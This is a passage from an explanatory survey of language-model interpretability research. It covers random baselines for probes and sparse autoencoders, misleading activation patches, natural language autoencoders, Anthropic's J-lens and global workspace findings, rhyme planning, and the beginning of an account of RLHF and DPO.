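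With 100 copies, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the trained network. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Probes for sentiment were much more accurate than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer were they significantly more accurate than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech were more accurate on the trained model only in the middle layers. Layers where the trained model had no clear advantage may still contain the information, but probe accuracy there doesn't separate what training added from what any network preserves about its input.

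In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M, and the random copies kept the trained token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while trained layers did somewhat better, and clearly better by the end of the network. This supports the view that embeddings and layers play different roles. The choice of baseline also matters, because a comparison with fully random copies would have attributed knowledge to the layers that was already in the embeddings.

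### Explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network "a low bar". More fundamentally, several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Suppose a model receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, both copy X, and the model outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test whether A explains the output, a researcher sets B to zero and finds that the output still equals X. Setting A to zero instead gives the same result, so the test supports B equally well. It also supports A and B together, because the output equals X when neither is set to zero. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether A or B explains the output, because they are equally simple.

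Setting A to 1 while X is 0 does separate the candidate explanations, because the model outputs 1 but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out an explanation that includes only A. The reverse test that Arora and colleagues ran on their neuron circuits would also work here, since deleting only one unit leaves the output unchanged. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which intervention will separate the candidate explanations.

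Because of this redundancy, an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the model does not use the deleted information. Other parts of the network can compensate, or the information may remain along other directions. For example, GPT-J still named the first letter of most tokens after MW and JB removed the direction for it. *Refit the Probe* (2026) states the general rule that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information.

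*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. It also recommends that they report their uncertainty and, if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

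The view that concepts are directions relies heavily on sparse autoencoders, whose features can look convincing one at a time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the usual scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

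- the normal trained model
- a copy with all weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- a similar copy that kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token embedding, so that a word never had the same vector twice

The dictionaries had 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, with 32 features active at once. For each of 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on texts that activated the feature. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature.

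In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the version with fresh noise scored close to chance. The trained version led more clearly in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random versions, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

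A good score shows that a description fits a feature, but the feature may not reflect anything the model learned. This concern is weaker for the most striking examples. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responded to text in several languages and to images, which a feature for a single token could not do.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known directions. Each vector had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 directions, some of which were much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth found 43%.

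Autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts held at or near random values scored about as well as normal ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of these baselines still left a lot of room for learning, because it let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. A vector at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

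### How an intervention can mislead

Even a test that edits the model failed to distinguish normal autoencoders from partly random ones. Interventions show that changing a vector affects the output, but the effect may come through a route the model does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network. It turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ passes x to the output. The value h₁ also varies with x, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always 0.

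Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patched vector is

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{4}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt 2} = (3, 2, 1)$$

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to store x, but the patch has used the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂. Replacing h₁ and h₂ completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

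Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should predict "Mary". They trained a direction among the neurons of layer 8's MLP block to change the answer as if the names had appeared in the other order. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, while patching all the neurons in the block made the preference 8% stronger. When they dropped the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the patch removed only 13.5%.

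Such directions are probably common. The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues also showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had found little sign of them.

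Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They calculate that even h₃, the value that carries the signal in the tiny network, keeps only 20% of its effect when they drop the ineffective part of the direction. But this figure depends on leaving the remaining part shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, the patch gives 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, so the tiny network can't settle the dispute.

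Their stronger objection is that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model share this job, so a part that shifts half of the preference matters. The −8% is still the most telling result, because it measures the whole block's contribution using activations from a real run. Even this comparison has limits. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching a residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector (141% against 124%).

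Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an intervention can easily move a vector outside its normal range. For example, if all normal vectors lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of about 1.41. They found such shifts with three common methods, including replacing vectors with their sparse autoencoder reconstructions.

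A shift caused by an intervention is harmless if it does not affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates a normally inactive route. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model by penalising them when training the intervention, without making the intervention less accurate. The penalty does not identify which shifts are harmful, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

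The risk is greatest for large changes, such as setting the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum. Patching in a whole vector from another real run, as Tuomi did with the hot-dog prompts, is safer, but that vector may still be unusual in the run it is patched into.

### Vectors described in plain English

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the probe's fixed labels with free text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modules that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one vector h, in place of a token embedding, and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average error

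$$\lVert h - \text{reconstructor}(\text{verbaliser}(h)) \rVert^2$$

The modules are first trained on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, after which they account for 30–40% of the variance in the vectors. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor, which raises the share to 60–80%.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so a private code would work just as well. The researchers checked for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

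They also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's vector. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

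This is causal evidence, but it required a large change to the vector. "Rabbit" disappeared only when the added vector was at least half as long as the original. A more precise test, replacing the original with the vector rebuilt from the edited description, did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement did change the rhyme in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

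In a more persuasive case, the descriptions led to a prediction that researchers confirmed outside the model, in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated, and they then found such examples.

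### Where the descriptions invent detail

The descriptions also contain false statements. One description, produced for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Even so, another model, given only the description, picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and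 the description contained "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These wrong names share letters with the right one, which may be enough to help the reconstructor.

The percentages probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. A model's plan to rhyme with "rabbit" is not in the source text, so a correct description of it would count as unsupported. Studies disagree about whether training increases the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant, while Lek and colleagues, who repeated the training on three open models, found that it rose as reconstruction improved.

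Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right vector. Consistent with this, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a closely related method identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors.

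Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder's descriptions reveal what a model uses. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then a question with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. A judge tried to identify the cause from the description alone. Its accuracy rose early in the autoencoder's training but did not improve with more training or a better design.

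Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a vector may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, no readout of a single vector can fully show whether the model uses a concept. Descriptions of vectors did better at revealing information that the model could not report. Qwen was more accurate about when a book was written, or about a writer's native language, when given descriptions of its own vectors than when given the text.

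### What each view would need to show

Comparing a result with a random baseline measures how much of it comes from the tool. Changing the vectors within their normal range tests whether the model uses what the tool found. Testing an explanation's predictions on new cases shows whether it fits only the data used to develop it. These checks take different forms for different views.

| View | Random baseline | Causal effect in normal conditions | Prediction on new cases |
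|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings store meaning | Shuffle the vectors among the tokens | Change the vectors slightly, in full sentences | Answers about words not used to find the direction |
| Layers build meaning | Keep the embeddings and randomise the layers | Patch whole vectors from other real sentences | Effects of the same patch on new words and phrases |
| Concepts are directions | Apply the same method to a random network | Steer only as far as the concept normally varies | Outputs for word pairs and relations not used in fitting |
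| Concepts are curved shapes | Shuffle the order of the days or numbers | Compare moves along the shape with equally long moves off it | The position of a value left out when fitting the curve |
| Neurons hold knowledge | Describe the neurons of a random network | Set a neuron to values it takes on ordinary text | Activity on unfamiliar text, such as jailbreak prompts |

Some existing results cover part of this, such as Hernandez and colleagues' predictions about new subjects and Busigin and Pinter's patches from real runs. The missing test for curved shapes is easy to run. One could fit the circle of weekdays without Tuesday and check whether the model outputs "Tuesday" when its vector is placed where Tuesday would fall on the circle.

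## Which representations shape the words a model generates

A model chooses each word from the final vector at the last position, so a concept in an earlier layer can affect the choice only by changing that vector. The concept might stay in the residual stream until the end, attention might copy it to a later position, or later layers might use it to compute something else. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model needs the concept "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Testing whether the model uses this concept requires one tool to read the intermediate representation and another to change it.

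### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding matrix directly, which works well near the end of a model. In earlier layers, the same concept may lie along a different direction, which later layers turn into the one that the unembedding matrix uses.

Suppose that in an early layer of a toy model, the first number in a vector stands for land and the second for money, and that the later layers swap the two. The unembedding matrix has the rows eroded = (0, 1) and reopened = (1, 0). The early vector (3, 1) is mostly about land, but the logit lens gives "reopened" a score of 3 and "eroded" a score of 1. To get the right order, the lens must apply the swap first:

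$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now "eroded" scores 3 and "reopened" scores 1.

Real layers are not linear, and what they do depends on the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, therefore estimates their average effect. For each layer ℓ, the J-lens uses the matrix

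$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_q}{\partial h_{\ell,p}} \text{ over passages and positions } p \le q$$

Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the vector at position p after layer ℓ, and $z_q$ is the final vector at q, which is the same position or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian, the kind of table that Hernandez and colleagues computed for single relations. The researchers used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. To read a vector, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the usual last steps of the model:

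$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the words that a vector generally makes more likely. Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model adds "basketball" to the vector at "Jordan". A lens that considers only the next word can miss this, because "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan". Nanda notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

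*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The logit lens did not show "spider" among the top tokens until after layer 26. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24.

The J-lens was worse than the logit lens and the tuned lens at predicting the next token, but it found intermediate steps more reliably than either on six sets of prompts where those steps were known. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. The tuned lens, an older method, learns a linear map for each layer to match the model's output as closely as possible. For one prompt, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the tuned lens already gave "red" at layer 38 (the paper numbers layers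 from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth).

### The J-space and how to edit it

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token in layer $\ell$. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for "eroded" is (1, 0), the direction that stands for land in the early layer.

A real vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors could produce almost any vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. The J-space is a set of rays, one for each token, if k is 1, and also includes the flat wedge between each pair of rays if k is 2. They usually set k to 25 or less, because in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, adding another J-lens vector beyond that typically improved the description of the residual stream no more than adding a random direction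 would. The J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors.

Twenty-five active tokens represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because one word can activate several related tokens. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens gave "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present at once across the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the contents of this workspace are closer to a single context than to dozens of independent items. The word "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain they helped develop, in which many specialised processes share a small amount of information.

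To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers swap it for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They first find the two weights c that best describe the model's vector h in terms of these columns, then exchange the weights:

$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

For example, if spider = (1, 0, 0), ant = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0, 5), the weights are 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". After the swap they are 0 and 2, so h′ = (1.2, 1.6, 5). The third number stays at 5 because both concept vectors are 0 there.

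### Reporting a concept and keeping one active

In the simplest experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was at the top of the J-lens. When they replaced the representation of "Soccer" with that of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The method partly guarantees this result, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on output words. A direction outside the J-space might have worked equally well. To check, the researchers computed a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by averaging the model's activity on requests to talk about that concept. They then split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part had only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping concepts along the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared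 with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the J-lens vectors.

Before the swap, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length. The J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the rescaling enlarged it almost four times as much as the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, but it exaggerates that part's advantage at normal size. In a more convincing test, the researchers held the concept's J-space weights at their original values, and the remainder's effect fell from 5% to zero, so even that small effect had passed through the J-space.

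The model can also keep a concept active while it writes about something else. Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" in a range of layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens gave "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied text.

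This should be called deliberate control only with caution, because mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to focus on it added only a little. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered its presence, though not to zero. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was Python. The instruction strongly raised "python" in the J-lens but barely moved a Python-code probe with its J-space part removed. Real Python code moved that probe a lot. The instruction therefore changed the J-space while barely changing how the model represented the code.

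### Steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer

In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The researchers tried such swaps on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

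But the vector for "spider" may overlap with the vector for "8", in which case swapping out "spider" would directly lower the score of "8". Nanda describes a similar possibility for countries. The vector for "Paris" might be roughly the vector for "France" plus a "capital city" direction. A model could then get from champagne to Paris by adding "French" and "capital city", without first identifying the country.

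In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model computes the two in separate steps, since otherwise both swaps should work in the same layers. Arithmetic provides further evidence of separate steps. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the J-lens in that order, and patching confirmed that each number mattered at about the depth where it appeared there.

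The researchers then repeated the earlier split with probes for the intermediate concepts on 90 questions.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space weights held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The remainder still had a considerable effect (28%), but most of that effect also passed through the J-space.

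A concept can shape the output in this way even if its word belongs to another language. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it answered with the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". This adds causal evidence to Wendler and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 has an English-leaning middle phase. It doesn't prove that the model translates through English, because, as Nanda notes, the vectors for the same word in two languages are probably similar, so swapping one may also change the other.

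### One "France" for several questions

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that researchers swapped a model's representation of "France" for "China" in the same way in four prompts. The model then answered "Beijing" for the capital, "Chinese" for the language, "Asia" for the continent and "Yuan" for the currency. This suggests that the four answers depend on a shared representation of the country, because changing a representation used for only one kind of question would affect only that kind of answer.

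The full test used countries, months, animals and numbers, with four kinds of question for each, such as a country's capital. Of 192 swaps, 76 produced the right answer for the new concept, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, as did 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps, but none of the 48 number swaps did.

The evidence for one reusable representation is therefore strong for countries and weak for other concepts. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The model may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in the middle layers along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number tokens. The circles that other researchers found for numbers in Llama would fit either explanation.

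The model's weights are also consistent with wide reuse. In the middle layers, the next feed-forward block amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but it amplifies the output vectors of single neurons no more than random directions. A small group of attention heads also copies J-space content between positions. Switching these heads off left 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when random heads were switched off. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions.

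### What still works without the J-space

Many tasks use the same information as these questions but do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". In other passages, they replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
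| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | yes | yes |
| Give the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue text with line breaks | breaks at about the right width | no change |

In the Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens for all four tasks, but only naming the language and answering questions about it depended on its presence there. The other two tasks are another case where researchers can decode a concept that the model doesn't use for the task. In the line-break task, numbers did not appear in the J-lens. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the line on a curve that its attention heads compare with the line width. If Sonnet 4.5 does the same, it can use the curve directly to break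 lines, and the count enters the J-space only when a question requires it.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next words to avoid simply deleting the answer. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an intermediate step. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, sentiment and grammar judgments, and finding answers in a passage. Performance on analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

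Scores on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test without answer options, also fell below Haiku's, so Anthropic's summary is too broad when it includes the recall of simple facts among the surviving abilities. Whether an ability survives may depend on whether the model has to produce an answer or only recognise one. Scores on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. A written step becomes part of the text, so the model can process it again from the first layer.

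Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic" and the others "flexible". They acknowledge that they can't predict which group a new task will fall into, so the labels describe the results more than they explain them.

### Three bands of depth

The J-lens gives different kinds of words at different depths in Sonnet 4.5:

1. In roughly the first third of the layers, the words are mostly noise.
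2. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they name concepts that often persist over several positions and need not appear in the text.
3. In the last few layers, they are mostly the word that the model is about to write.

Noise in the early layers could mean that no such concepts exist there, or that the J-lens can't detect them so far from the output. One experiment located the first boundary without using the lens. The researchers replaced the token embedding of a country in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

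$$e = (1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

As α rose from 0 to 1, the vectors in early layers moved smoothly from country B to country A. From about layer 38, the vectors stayed close to country B and then jumped to country A. The model had turned an ambiguous input into a definite concept. This is evidence of a real change at that depth, but a better lens might still find something in earlier layers.

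The same concept can also have different effects at different depths. Dehaene and Naccache suggested testing whether the model can avoid a word that a sentence implies. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. The model was asked in one task to name that country and in another to name a different one. Removing "France" from the later part of the middle band made the model less likely to name it in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier part hardly affected the first task, but made the model about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. So the late representation mainly promotes the word "France", and the model needs the early one to avoid writing it.

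The boundaries may differ between models. Nanda and two colleagues applied the J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B and found a less tidy division, with four or five overlapping bands.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A concept can shape a model's words well before the model names it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the carrot couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave to Opus 4.6. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, it ended with "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the choice of the last word had influenced them.

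Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found the same effect in Sonnet 4.5 with the J-lens. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens gave "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the swap affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

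These few examples come from Anthropic's own models, and it is less clear how common such planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used simpler methods that work on many models, and found that steering could change a rhyme in advance in all of them. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of more than ten sizes. The probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and worked better in larger models, but patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on this information.

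The two results can both be true. Steering shows that a model can respond to a strong added signal for a rhyme, while patching in activity from a normal run tests whether the model usually relies on such a signal. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if the same representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as when a feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones rarely planned far ahead.

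Nanda's group also failed to reproduce the rhyme results with the J-lens in Qwen 3.6 27B, and Nanda suggests that experimental error or a weaker model could be the reason. Therefore, only some language models plan rhymes.

### Where the J-lens falls short

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it handles concepts badly if their names take several tokens. For "photosynthesis", the best it could produce was the fragment "phot". To fix this, the researchers built vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activity just before each word was due to appear, then adjusting for how that activity normally varies. Using these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, this version sometimes jumps ahead to the answer.

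The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related. If it returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", the list doesn't show that the spider has the legs or that there are eight of them. The model may represent these relations in a form that a list of words cannot capture.

Even for single words, the averaged Jacobian gives only an approximate direction. Nanda expects it to miss some concepts and give some false positives. He considers these errors more serious for interventions than for readouts, because an edit adds the direction's errors along with the intended concept. The J-lens needs little data, since in the paper's tests even a lens computed from ten passages was better than the logit lens.

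Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B only partly succeeded. The tests on other languages and typing errors worked, but those on arithmetic and rhymes failed. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer directly always worked at least as well as swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs with closely related vectors, such as France and Paris. The strongest evidence for hidden intermediate steps therefore still comes from Claude models, whose weights outside researchers cannot inspect.

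### What the results mean for the five views

The evidence most strongly supports the view that layers build meaning. The model infers "spider" from a description that doesn't contain the word, and clear concepts appear in the lens only after about a third of the layers. The evidence also supports the view that concepts are directions, since swapping the weights of two vectors can change several kinds of answer in the appropriate way.

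But the J-space contains only a small part of what the model represents. Most sparse autoencoder features lie largely outside it, and many of these concern syntax or other details of the text. The J-lens also seems to only approximate the directions the model uses. In some layers, the next feed-forward block amplified the autoencoder features that best matched the J-space even more than it amplified J-lens vectors.

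The line-break result shows that a curved representation can shape the text without passing through the J-space, so the two forms can serve different tasks in the same model. The results bear less directly on token embeddings, because the J-lens vectors come from the unembedding matrix, not from the fixed vectors the model starts with, although some models use one matrix for both. The results suggest that the vocabulary influences how the middle layers represent concepts, but they do not suggest that a word's meaning is already complete in its embedding.

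Dehaene and Naccache stress that the J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units, not a separate population of neurons. This is compatible with the view that neurons store knowledge. After a J-lens swap replaces "France" with "China", the model still has to get "Beijing" from its weights, and the swap does not show which ones. Researchers could find out by making the swap and then switching off individual neurons and attention heads until the model no longer answers "Beijing".

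## What preference-based fine-tuning changes inside a model

After pre-training a language model to predict text, developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this post-training uses judgements that one response is better than another. This preference-based training can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so comparing the model before and after training is another way to look for concepts inside it. If the training changed what the model knows about insults or danger, for example, the part that holds this knowledge should look different afterwards.

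### From comparisons to rewards

OpenAI used preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Hired labellers wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
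2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several of the model's responses. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences.
3. On another 31,000 prompts, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

Only the second and third steps, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), use preferences. Many later models also go through reinforcement learning on maths or coding problems whose answers a program can check. A difference between a base model and its finished version may therefore come from training that used no preference data.

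The reward model gives each response a number r, and the usual assumption is that only the difference between two numbers matters:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, people should choose the first response 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

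Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from the copy's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual text, on which the reward model is unreliable.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same goal needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. For any reward r, the model that maximises the formula above is

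$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

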